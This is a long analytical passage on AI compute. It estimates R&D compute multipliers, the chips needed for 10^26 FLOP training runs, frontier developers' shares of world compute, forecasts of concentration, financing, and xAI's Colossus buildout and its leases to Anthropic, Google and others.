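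MiniMax's figure is the least certain. A large part of it comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost $5 million to $51 million to train. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12%, with a 90% interval of 6% to 24%, but this is too low because the R&D total still includes the experiments for Hailuo. A separate Epoch AI breakdown also gives almost the same R&D compute spending, $142 million, for only the first nine months of 2025 rather than the full year. If that is right and spending continued at the same rate, the full-year total would have been about $190 million, and the final runs' share would be 17%.

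Z.ai's share may be too high because its R&D figure covers fees to outside compute providers but not the cost of its own hardware. Epoch AI places $183 million of the $216 million in the first half of 2025, so a slightly different delay between spending and release could also change the result a lot.

MiniMax and Z.ai spend a smaller share of their compute budgets on serving users than OpenAI does. R&D took 79% of MiniMax's compute spending in the first nine months of 2025 and 95% of Z.ai's in the first half. Anthropic's share was 60% in 2025, with $4.1 billion for training and about $2.7 billion for serving.

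### A stricter test of "enough"

The R&D multiplier can convert the number of chips needed for a single run into the number needed for a whole research programme. It measures spending, which is a reasonable proxy for chip-time but not for FLOP. The ratio in FLOP is probably lower, because experiments tend to have lower utilization than final runs when jobs fail, wait in queues or need debugging. Spending is still the better measure for counting chips, because a chip that sits idle between experiments isn't available for other work.

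It would be wrong to multiply 33,000 chips by ten, however, because a laboratory can do its experiments in the months before and after the run. Using 33,000 H100s for 90 days is equivalent to using 8,100 for a year. With OpenAI's multiplier, a developer that trains one such model a year would need about 85,000:

| Basis | R&D multiplier | H100e needed all year | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
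| Final run only | 1 | 8,100 (33,000 for 90 days) | $140 million |
| MiniMax | 4.4 | 36,000 | $630 million |
| Z.ai | 8.1 | 66,000 | $1.2 billion |
| OpenAI | 10.4 | 85,000 | $1.5 billion |

By OpenAI's standard, a laboratory needs about two and a half times as many chips as the final training run alone requires, for four times as long. MiniMax's $141 million would have paid for almost exactly one run of 10^26 FLOP at these prices, leaving nothing for experiments.

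OpenAI probably had slightly less than the required 85,000 H100e available for R&D at the end of 2023. If it used 74% of its 103,000 H100e for R&D, the same share as in 2024, it had 76,000. Two years later, half of its capacity was about 870,000 H100e, ten times the requirement. A company that uses half its compute to serve users would need about 170,000 H100e in total, but a government laboratory or a company with other income would not need to serve users.

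OpenAI's disclosed capacity offers a rough check on the multiplier. If its capacity grew at a steady rate through 2024, it averaged about 214,000 H100e, of which 158,000 would have gone to R&D. GPT-4.5's run used 63,000 chips for 122 days, equivalent to 21,000 chips for a year. Dividing the R&D average by that figure gives a multiplier of 7.5 for GPT-4.5 alone, compared with 13 when calculated in dollars. Ten is a fair middle value, but the multiplier was probably higher in 2025, when GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's and the R&D budget was larger.

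The requirement also grows in proportion to the size of the final run. With a multiplier of 10.4, a laboratory training a model the size of Grok 4 would need about 420,000 H100e running all year, more than OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2024.

### Copying instead of experimenting

The multiplier describes what these companies chose to spend, and a follower may need far less. Some of OpenAI's experiments were for later models, and others tested ideas that didn't work. A developer behind the frontier can learn from papers and rumours, train on a leading model's output (distillation), or study that model's behaviour to work out how it was built. Knowing that something is possible also narrows the search for a way to do it.

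Denain and Wu reason that followers should therefore put a larger share of their R&D compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but it also had substantial help, since Anthropic says it extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share is also close to OpenAI's if the Hailuo models are excluded. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

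The share isn't a very good test anyway, because if copying lets a developer spend less on both experiments and the final run, the total bill falls but the share might not change. OpenAI's R&D compute cost 23 times as much as Z.ai's and 35 times as much as MiniMax's. Followers can come fairly close on these smaller budgets. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in October 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.3 performed about as well on cybersecurity tests as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Z.ai may have been spending much more by then, but the objection looks at least partly right about capability.

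It is less clear that copying works for a run of 10^26 FLOP. All of Z.ai's final runs in the period cost $27 million, which buys only about 10^25 FLOP at the prices and utilization that Denain and Wu assumed. Closed developers publish little about their largest runs, so a follower has less to copy at that scale and would have to find some of the problems itself.

A developer that wants to overtake the leaders has to make its own discoveries, which is hard to do without experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45. In this model, a laboratory with equal labour but a tenth of the R&D compute would progress about 35% as fast. The exponents are debatable and the formula has no term for copying, but it gives some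 idea of the disadvantage once there is nothing left to copy.

The right threshold therefore depends on the purpose of the count. A government that wants to prevent even one dangerous training run should assume that copying works and count every actor with 33,000 H100e for 90 days. For estimating how many companies can compete year after year, a threshold closer to 85,000 H100e for the whole year is more realistic.

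Even that requirement may be too strict for a capable newcomer. xAI trained Grok 4 at a site with about 200,000 H100e, and the run used the equivalent of 40,000 H100e for a year. If xAI did nearly all its research there, its multiplier can't have been much above five, which would put the requirement for 10^26 FLOP at about 40,000 H100e. But the estimate of Grok 4's compute is uncertain, and if the run was a third as large, the multiplier could have been as high as 15.

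## Five frontier developers and their share of world compute

Five American developers, including OpenAI, each had more than 600,000 H100e at the end of 2025. A company that does research and serves customers as OpenAI does needs about 170,000 H100e to train one 10^26 FLOP model a year, so even the smallest of the five had more than three times that amount. Together, the five probably used less than half of the AI chips in operation. The remaining chips could in theory have supported hundreds of 10^26 FLOP training runs at once, but few other organisations could have carried out even one.

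Epoch AI gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of operating stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
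| All five | 6.13 million | not given | 38% |

Meta Superintelligence Labs develops Meta's most advanced models. The last column is based on an assumed 16 million H100e operating worldwide. The bottom row is the sum of the central estimates. If their errors were independent, the true total would probably be between 5.1 and 7.4 million H100e. OpenAI may have had slightly more compute than Google DeepMind, but their intervals overlap so much that the reverse could easily be true.

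The list covers only American developers. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that its researchers know the US industry best, but also believe these five had more compute than anyone else in 2025 and 2026.

### How Epoch AI makes the estimates

OpenAI disclosed its power capacity, so the estimate of its compute is fairly direct. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relies on a leaked OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Because a rival's guess is weak evidence, Epoch AI uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. About half of that power probably ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide about 750 H100e per megawatt, and the rest ran Nvidia and Google chips, which provide about 980. The average is 865 H100e per megawatt, which gives a total of 1.19 million H100e.

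Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was $6.8 billion, 42% of OpenAI's, but the memo's figure for its power is about three quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or Amazon's chips may have been cheaper. Two Amazon campuses probably provided Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium chips, on top of the Nvidia and Google chips it rented elsewhere, which lends some support to Anthropic's total.

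The two companies' figures also differ slightly in scope. Anthropic's total includes the chips on which cloud companies serve Claude to their own customers, because Anthropic pays for them. These chips make up roughly 10% of its total. OpenAI's total probably leaves out the equivalent chips at Microsoft. If both totals covered the same kinds of chips, the gap between them would be wider than the table shows.

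SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because it ran nearly all its work at two Memphis sites whose chip counts it has stated. Those sites had 554,000 H100e, and Epoch AI adds about 61,000 for other sites and rented capacity. Epoch AI also allows for a one-in-three chance that part of a later phase was already running, which raises the central estimate to 635,000.

For Google, the chips are less of a mystery than their allocation. Epoch AI estimates that the company owned 4.98 million H100e, of which about 69% had been installed, or 3.42 million. Google's chief financial officer said that around half of its machine-learning compute went to the cloud business in 2025. That half includes some of DeepMind's work, because Google sells its Gemini models to businesses through the cloud division. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

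DeepMind's share = (0.50 × 35%) + (0.50 × 57%) = 46%

Multiplying 3.42 million by 46% gives 1.58 million H100e. Both percentages involve a lot of guesswork. DeepMind's share of the whole could be anywhere from 32% to 67%, and that range alone makes the final answer uncertain by a factor of two.

The evidence for the split is indirect. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $16.8 billion of central expenses in 2025, mostly for shared AI research. That is nearly 90% of what OpenAI spent on R&D, and Google's own chips probably cost it less than half as much to use as rented Nvidia ones. This suggests that DeepMind had something like a million H100e for research alone. The research firm SemiAnalysis attributed 40% of Google's capacity to DeepMind's training. Adding the chips that serve Gemini to consumers would bring DeepMind's share above half. If the cloud business had the other half,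 almost nothing would be left for search, advertising and Google's other uses of AI.

Meta's total also includes compute that its AI laboratory doesn't use. The company owned about 2.3 million H100e, of which 1.72 million were probably running, and it used much of this capacity to select the posts and adverts people see on Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI estimates that the laboratory had 52% of the running chips, within a range of 33% to 81%, but calls this allocation "vibe-sy". It adds about 91,000 H100e of rented capacity to the laboratory's share.

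Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but its laboratory could still have received most of the AI spending. If 70% of capital spending was on AI, the other 30% would count as core business, and recommendation systems would need only another 21% to make a majority. That would be 30% of the AI spending, leaving 70% for the laboratory. Later in the year, Meta spent heavily on hiring and promised its researchers "industry-leading levels of compute", so the laboratory's share may have been rising quickly at the time of the estimate.

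### The companies that own the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the largest owners, five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), had 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Of the five, only Google and Meta also have laboratories among the five largest users. Part of the hyperscalers' growing share is presumably chips they bought to rent to OpenAI and Anthropic.

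Google had about a quarter of the world total, more than any other company. Epoch AI attributes its lead to the TPU, Google's in-house AI chip, which made up three quarters of its fleet. Under Epoch AI's central assumptions, DeepMind's models used 46% of Google's operating chips, cloud customers' other work used 33%, and Google's remaining products used 22%. Half of the fleet served the cloud business, but only about a third did work unrelated to Google's own models.

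The 71% figure measures loosely defined control over hardware. Epoch AI does not apply strict legal criteria when it assigns chips to companies, and outside investors may own part of a data centre that Epoch lists under one company's name. The figure is useful to a regulator who wants to monitor chips through the companies that host them.

Microsoft and Amazon are hard to count because they rent out compute and also have their own model-building teams. Epoch AI considers those teams much less advanced than the ones at Google and Meta and presumes they use less compute. Josh You, who wrote Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis of how much compute the leading laboratories use, left both companies out but thought their teams might already be "quite compute-rich".

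It seems reasonable to include Amazon and Microsoft among the actors with enough compute for a 10^26 FLOP run. Five hyperscalers held 71% of the 20 million H100e sold, or about 14.2 million. Subtracting Google's and Meta's chips leaves 6.9 million for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs 33,000, less than half a percent of that, so Amazon and Microsoft could surely spare enough even with most of their chips committed to customers. Oracle mainly rents out its AI chips, so it belongs only on the list of owners.

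That makes at least seven American companies with a large-model team and ample compute. Whether Microsoft and Amazon also count as frontier developers depends on the models they have trained, not on how many chips they hold. Their totals also shouldn't include chips that OpenAI or Anthropic is using, since that would count the same hardware twice.

### What the remaining chips could do

Josh You concluded in May 2026 that the five developers probably had less than half of the world's operating AI compute. He estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20% to 30%, depending on how long chips take to install, and that the laboratories at Google and Meta together had about 15%. The chips that cloud companies use to serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models might add as much as 5%.

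Epoch AI's more detailed estimates from September support this, but only narrowly if installation is slow. With a two-quarter delay, about 12 million H100e were operating, and the five developers' 6.13 million would be 51% of that. But a longer delay also means that fewer of Google's and Meta's chips were running. With the low ends of Epoch AI's ranges for those two fleets, the five developers' total falls to about 5.6 million, or 47%.

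The chips they were not using therefore came to 9.9 million H100e with a one-quarter delay and about 6.4 million with a two-quarter delay. This is how many developers those chips could have supported at once, if someone had divided them perfectly:

| What each developer does | H100e needed | Developers, if 9.9 million remain | Developers, if 6.4 million remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 10^26 FLOP run over 90 days | 33,000 | 300 | 190 |
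| One such run a year, plus research at OpenAI's rate | 85,000 | 116 | 75 |
| The same, with half of all compute serving users | 170,000 | 58 | 37 |
| One run a year of Grok 4's size, plus research | 420,000 | 24 | 15 |

The 300 in the first row measures how little of the world's hardware a 10^26 FLOP run occupies. It isn't a plausible number of developers, most obviously because the chips are already in use. By Epoch AI's central estimates, about 1.6 million H100e of the remainder ran recommendation systems and other internal products at Google and Meta. Meta's advertising business takes in over $200 billion a year, so the company would have little reason to interrupt the systems that choose its adverts to rent out a few months of training time worth $140 million.

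Many of the other chips are committed under long contracts. SemiAnalysis calls five-year terms typical for large cloud deals, and Josh You warns that even the leading laboratories may find it difficult and expensive to obtain more of the world's supply. A new developer would often have to rent at short notice, which costs more. Anthropic paid $5.0 billion for short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. Its stock-market filing describes this as costing "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year deals (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Rental prices per GPU-hour had risen by about 30% earlier in the year.

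Location also limits how many of these chips can be used for training, because they must be in large enough clusters, and nobody has published how many are. A single company may also hold enough chips for many runs. Google's cloud customers used about 1.1 million H100e, enough for more than 30 of the runs in the first row, but Google would still be one developer if it took all of those chips back.

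Chips can change hands, but the leading laboratories can usually outbid newcomers for them, as when Anthropic rented the whole of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. Some of the remaining compute is therefore best understood as capacity the five could expand into.

### Are two companies absorbing the supply?

The five developers' share grew in 2025. Epoch AI has rougher estimates for the end of 2024, which allow a comparison:

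| | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1.74 million | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 5.7× |
| Meta's AI laboratory | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI (then xAI) | 203,000 | 0.62 million | 3.0× |
| All five | 1.47 million | 6.13 million | 4.2× |
| All chips sold | 6.9 million | 20 million | 2.9× |

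The five developers' share of all chips sold rose from 21% to 31% in a year, and the combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from 9% to 15%. These shares are lower than the shares of operating chips given earlier because they also count chips awaiting installation in the total. The 2024 figure for DeepMind is especially uncertain, with an interval of 214,000 to 775,000, and Epoch AI calls the assumption behind it "a fairly unprincipled guess". But the figures for OpenAI's growth are based on its own disclosures, and its compute clearly grew faster than the world's.

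Josh You illustrates where this could lead with a simple calculation. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their capacity every year while the world's capacity triples. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 a year:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

In his illustration, the five developers' share of world compute doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. He calls the illustration naive, and it isn't a forecast, but it uses growth rates close to those of 2025.

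By November 2026, Epoch AI had found that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock of computing power eventually will too. But the developers' rates are for dollars spent and the chip rate is for computing power, so comparing them directly assumes that a dollar buys the same amount of compute every year.

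The same money usually buys more compute each year. Josh You puts the historical improvement in AI chips' cost-effectiveness at about 30% a year, but rental prices rose 30% in 2026, so the same money rented less compute. The next table applies each possibility to the two companies' combined 18% of operating chips at the end of 2025, except in the top row, which shows his own illustration and starts from 20%.

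| Assumption | OpenAI's growth | Anthropic's growth | World's growth | Share, end of 2026 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Josh You's illustration | 4× | 4× | 3× | 27% | 47% | 84% |
| A dollar buys the same compute each year | 3× | 4× | 2.5× | 25% | 49% | over 100% |
| A dollar buys 30% more each year | 3.9× | 5.2× | 2.5× | 32% | over 100% | over 100% |
| Compute costs 30% more each year | 2.3× | 3.1× | 2.5× | 19% | 22% | 28% |

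A share over 100% is impossible, so the growth rates must change by the date the illustration reaches one. The November data appear to fit the illustration quite well, because slower growth at OpenAI and slower growth in the world's supply roughly cancel out. But the result depends heavily on prices. If compute kept getting more expensive, the two companies could keep tripling and quadrupling their budgets and still have less than a third of the world's chips in 2030.

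Anthropic's 2026 accounts show the difference between spending and capacity. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. It spent about $3 billion of the first-half total in the first quarter. If Anthropic then had the 1.19 million H100e estimated for the end of 2025, it paid about $1.17 per H100e-hour.

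At that price, the third-quarter bill, excluding short-term compute, would have rented about 1.9 million H100e. The filing doesn't give the higher price of short-term compute, but if it was two to four times as much, the other $5.0 billion rented another 0.5 to 1.0 million. Anthropic's total capacity would then have been 2.4 to 2.9 million H100e, a little over double its capacity at the start of the year, while its quarterly spending had more than tripled. The world's operating stock would have reached about 28 million, so Anthropic's share had risen from 7% to perhaps 9% or 10%.

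This rough calculation suggests that compute is concentrating, but more slowly than the spending figures imply. It also makes some forecasts look ambitious. Josh You cites outside predictions that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. That would be around 6 million H100e each if most of the chips were new. To reach it, Anthropic would have to double its capacity again in the last few months of the year.

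Such concentration doesn't necessarily reduce the number of actors above a fixed threshold. At the end of 2025, the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic were not using could have supported about 400 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. In the table's second scenario, the two companies have 49% of the world's chips by the end of 2028, but the total stock has grown so much that the other 51% could support about 3,800 such runs. However, if the frontier moves, with the largest run always using the same percentage of the world's chips, other actors have less room to come within a factor of ten of it, because their share of the stock falls from 82% to 51%.

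### The AI 2027 compute forecast

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about how AI might develop, predicted this concentration in April 2025, before most of the data existed. It projected that the world's stock of compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e to 100 million by December 2027, and that the leading company's share would rise from about 5% at the end of 2024 to between 15% and 20%.

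The total stock has so far grown slightly faster than Dean predicted. He expected 18 million H100e by the end of 2025 and 40 million a year later. Epoch AI later estimated that 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025, and 2.5-fold growth would bring the total to about 50 million by the end of 2026. Dean also underestimated the leading developer's compute budget. His two slightly different tables project spending of $30 billion to $40 billion for 2026, but OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion.

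Dean's figures for the five developers match Epoch AI's surprisingly well. Their combined share at the end of 2024 was 21% by both estimates, and Dean expected it to reach about 65% by the end of 2027. Steady growth between those two points would have given them 31% of chips sold at the end of 2025, the same as Epoch AI's estimate. Some of this agreement is luck, since Dean overestimated both Anthropic's capacity and the world's stock in 2024.

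The last part of the forecast is harder to believe. Dean assumed that Google and Meta would devote 90% and 80% of their chips to advanced AI by the end of 2027, up from about 30%. Google told investors in February 2026 that just over half of its machine-learning compute would go to the cloud business that year, so it could reach 90% only if DeepMind's own models came to dominate that business. Dean also estimates that xAI would use 12% of the world's chips but own only 9%, even though he says it would use exactly what it owned. His projections for 2027 rely on AI taking over much of the research at the leading company, which would then want compute for reasons that no ordinary business has.

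### Money and chips

Continued growth at these rates would be very expensive. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI forecasts internally that it will reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, the additional capacity would cost around $380 billion over two years.

So far the hyperscalers have paid for most construction. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their expected capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion and noted that even this would not meet demand. Epoch AI projected in June that by the third quarter of 2026 the five largest would spend more on capital projects than their operations bring in. They would then have to borrow, draw on savings or bring in outside investors.

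Lenders have been willing to finance frontier developers' compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that nearly $50 billion of debt is funding an expansion that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Another $15.2 billion is for building five data centres. Anthropic's payments cover the debt, and it never has to pay the full purchase price up front.

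The suppliers guarantee much of this. Broadcom, which makes the TPUs with Google, agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google supports the rent on the data centres. The largest guaranteed portion of the chip debt pays 5.75% interest, and the unguaranteed $4.5 billion pays 8.5%. The difference in rates overstates the value of Broadcom's guarantee, because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit the leading laboratories in the near term.

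This argument is persuasive for Anthropic but less so for other developers. A supplier guarantees a customer's debt because it expects that customer to buy a lot of hardware for years. A developer that wants 85,000 H100e to prove itself can't promise comparable purchases, so the arrangements that relax the limit on Anthropic may widen its lead over newcomers.

The sums already committed also far exceed $50 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic has promised to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. The company has $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Its revenue grew by 47% over the quarter, down from 144% in the quarter before. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still more than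 quadruple in a year, enough to keep up with the compute bill. If growth slowed to doubling every year, as is normal for a company that has become very large, Anthropic could no longer quadruple its spending each year without borrowing much more.

Chip production limits how quickly developers can turn money into compute. Epoch AI found that the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two. Factories had spare capacity to make the processors themselves. Dean had predicted the same bottlenecks and expected them to hold growth in chip production to about 1.65-fold a year, with better designs adding another 1.35-fold. Supply of a particular product can still jump, as when TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

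Dean expects that after 2027, AI chips will need so much of the world's advanced manufacturing capacity that growth in production will slow to about 1.25-fold a year. With the same improvement in designs, computing power would grow about 1.7-fold a year. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept tripling and quadrupling their capacity, they would need every AI chip in the world by the middle of 2029.

Josh You reaches a similar conclusion by looking at costs. Once the leading laboratories have most of the world's compute, their share can grow little further, and their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's total. To keep quadrupling it, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which he thinks is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. He expects progress to continue even without that speedup.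 If spending stayed flat, the stock of chips would still grow for years, and developers would keep training new models on it.

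## xAI: building enough compute to enter, then renting it out

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. By February 2025 the company had trained Grok 3, the first model in Epoch AI's data to use more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, in a data centre it had built. Fifteen months later it rented the whole data centre to Anthropic. xAI is the best recent evidence that a newcomer can train models at the largest scale, but it may not have kept much compute to do so again.

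### Colossus 1 and Colossus 2

In the summer of 2024, xAI took over a closed Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and filled it with 100,000 H100s in 122 days, according to *xAI's Colossus Cluster* by measuredai. Epoch AI dates the site's first 100,000 H100e to early September 2024 and the next 100,000 to February 2025. By March 2025, the hardware had cost about $7 billion and the site needed about 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households use, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The site, Colossus 1, has since grown to 276,000 H100e, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts its capital cost at $12.9 billion.

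Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s would need about 135 days for that, so a run that started in early September would have ended in mid-January, a month before the release. This is only a rough check on the estimate, but even a third of the estimated compute would be above 10^26 FLOP.

Colossus 2, also in Memphis, went up almost as fast. xAI began clearing land in February 2025 and had 278,000 H100e running by October. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the site at 1.1 million H100e by mid-June 2026, at a capital cost of $35.8 billion. A 90-day run on the whole site could reach about 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP, seven times Grok 4's training compute. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and said in a May filing, quoted by Willison (2026), that it was training Grok 5 there.

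### What entry took

xAI's spending was far beyond what its sales could support. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended filing for its stock-market listing, covers xAI and the social network X as one AI business. In 2025 that business had revenue of $3.2 billion, an operating loss of $6.4 billion and capital expenditure of $12.7 billion. It spent another $7.7 billion on capital projects in the first quarter of 2026. After the merger, xAI could draw on SpaceX's satellite internet business, which had an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, and on a listing that The Next Web expected to raise around $75 billion.

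The company also had to persuade Nvidia to supply it. In September 2024, 100,000 H100s were probably 3% or 4% of all the AI computing power in operation. That was a large allocation for a one-year-old company, and money alone might not have secured it during a shortage.

Power came partly from gas turbines that xAI installed itself. For Colossus 2, it put them just across the state border in Mississippi, which Epoch AI thinks may have been to get approval sooner. At Colossus 1, xAI saved time by using an existing factory building and by not waiting for a full grid connection.

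Staff are harder to assess because they can't be judged from chip counts or satellite photographs. The dates provide a little evidence, though. If Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3 is right, xAI's engineers reached normal utilization within months on one of the largest clusters anyone had operated. EngGPT2 and Beam reached only about 20% utilization on far smaller clusters.

### Could another company do it in 2026?

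Colossus 2 cost about $32,000 per H100e. At that price, the capital needed depends almost entirely on the goal:

| Goal | H100e | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|
| One 10^26 FLOP run over 90 days | 33,000 | $1.1 billion |
| One such run a year, plus research at OpenAI's rate | 85,000 | $2.7 billion |
| One run of Grok 4's size over 90 days | 163,000 | $5.2 billion |
| A site as large as Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | $36 billion |

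A small buyer would probably pay more per chip. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, at $39.3 billion for 818,000 H100e, which works out to about $48,000 per H100e. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, cost $31.2 billion for slightly over a million H100e, a little less per H100e than Colossus 2.

Many companies could afford the first row, and a well-funded start-up could manage the second. The last row costs about eight to ten times what xAI's first 100,000 H100s cost in 2024. Its 1.1 million H100e are about 4% of the world's operating stock, which is close to the share those first chips made up. A newcomer repeating xAI's full buildout would therefore need a similar share of the supply, but ten times the money and nearly a gigawatt of power (San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average).

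xAI took almost 16 months to go from clearing land to 1.1 million H100e. A company that started now and kept that pace would finish in spring 2028. By then, Meta's Hyperion site would have 3.7 million H100e, according to a June 2026 projection by Epoch AI. The newcomer's site would be less than a third of that size, though still well within a factor of ten.

Companies can enter more cheaply by renting compute than by building it. Reflection AI, a start-up, will pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029 to use xAI's hardware (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). If it pays the same price per chip as Google, another SpaceX customer, it would get about 18,000 of Nvidia's newer GPUs, or 45,000 H100e. Running them for 90 days would give about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. So a company that owns no large data centre may already be able to do a 10^26 FLOP run for about $450 million in rent.

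### The leases

Anthropic was the first large customer. It had planned for tenfold annual growth, but in early 2026 its revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80-fold, and it was short of compute. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported on 7 May that Anthropic would rent all of Colossus 1, which has over 220,000 GPUs. Two weeks later, SpaceX disclosed a price of $1.25 billion a month and added part of Colossus 2 to the deal. The often-repeated figure of $15 billion a year comes from that monthly price and is now out of date.

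In October, Anthropic's own stock-market filing gave much larger terms. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports a series of agreements worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings and finds that the monthly fee would reach about $3.1 billion (about $37 billion a year) once SpaceX had delivered everything, which Anthropic expected in December.

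| Customer | Monthly fee | Capacity | Earliest notice to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June terms | $1.25 billion | 325,000 GPUs | after three months |
| Anthropic, October terms | $3.1 billion at full delivery | not given | January and March 2027 |
| Google | $920 million from October 2026 | 110,000 GPUs | 2027 |
| Reflection AI | $150 million | not given | not given |

Google's terms come from Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026), except for the exit date, which comes from SpaceX's filing, as reported in Kowalski's *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (2026). Either Anthropic or SpaceX can end their agreements with 90 days' notice after the initial period, and Google can leave on the same notice. The deals are therefore less firm than their long end dates suggest.

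Once all the compute is delivered, the three customers would pay about $50 billion a year, roughly the capital cost of both Colossus sites. This gives SpaceX a clear reason to prefer renting out the chips to using them for Grok. By November, renting compute brought in more than half of the company's revenue, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026), and Musk was cutting back internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine.

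Musk has since said that Google wants more compute. He has also said that Anthropic wants another 10 gigawatts (Seyfferth, 2026, *Musk*), which would be nearly eight times the combined power of both Colossus sites. Musk is the seller, and neither statement is a contract.

xAI may have little compute left for its own training. Under the June terms, Anthropic had all of Colossus 1 and about 105,000 GPUs at Colossus 2. If Google's 110,000 GPUs are also at Colossus 2, the two customers had about half of that site, leaving xAI some 570,000 H100e, which would have been ample for training Grok 5. But the October terms added $1.85 billion a month, which at Google's price would rent another 560,000 H100e, nearly all of the remainder. If Anthropic instead paid 50% more per chip than Google, and Reflection AI had its 45,000 H100e, xAI would still have about 150,000 H100e, enough to train another Grok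 3 in 90 days. Epoch AI expects a third building to add about 700,000 H100e by February 2027, so any shortage may be brief.

### Owner, user, developer

On a list of owners, the leases change nothing. SpaceX still has title to about 1.4 million H100e.

A list of users changes more but barely gets longer. SpaceX's chips now serve xAI's own team, Anthropic, Google, Reflection AI and Cursor, a coding software company that SpaceX has agreed to merge with. Anthropic and Google were already on the list, and Google described its rented chips as a bridge to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, so it wants them for serving customers. Reflection AI is probably the only addition. If xAI really has rented out nearly everything, it would drop off the list for now, leaving the total unchanged.

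xAI stays on a list of developers above 10^26 FLOP whatever it does with its chips, because it has already trained Grok 3 and Grok 4. Reflection AI joins that list only when it finishes a model of that size. A developer count at a fixed threshold can't fall unless companies merge or close, which makes it a poor guide to who could start a run tomorrow.

For anyone trying to limit large training runs, the exit clauses matter as much as the current users. SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that it could easily redeploy Anthropic's capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. If SpaceX gave notice at the first opportunity, it would have the chips back in April and May 2027. It seems sensible to keep counting xAI as an actor with enough compute, though it would have to wait a few months to use it.

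### Who has had the largest site

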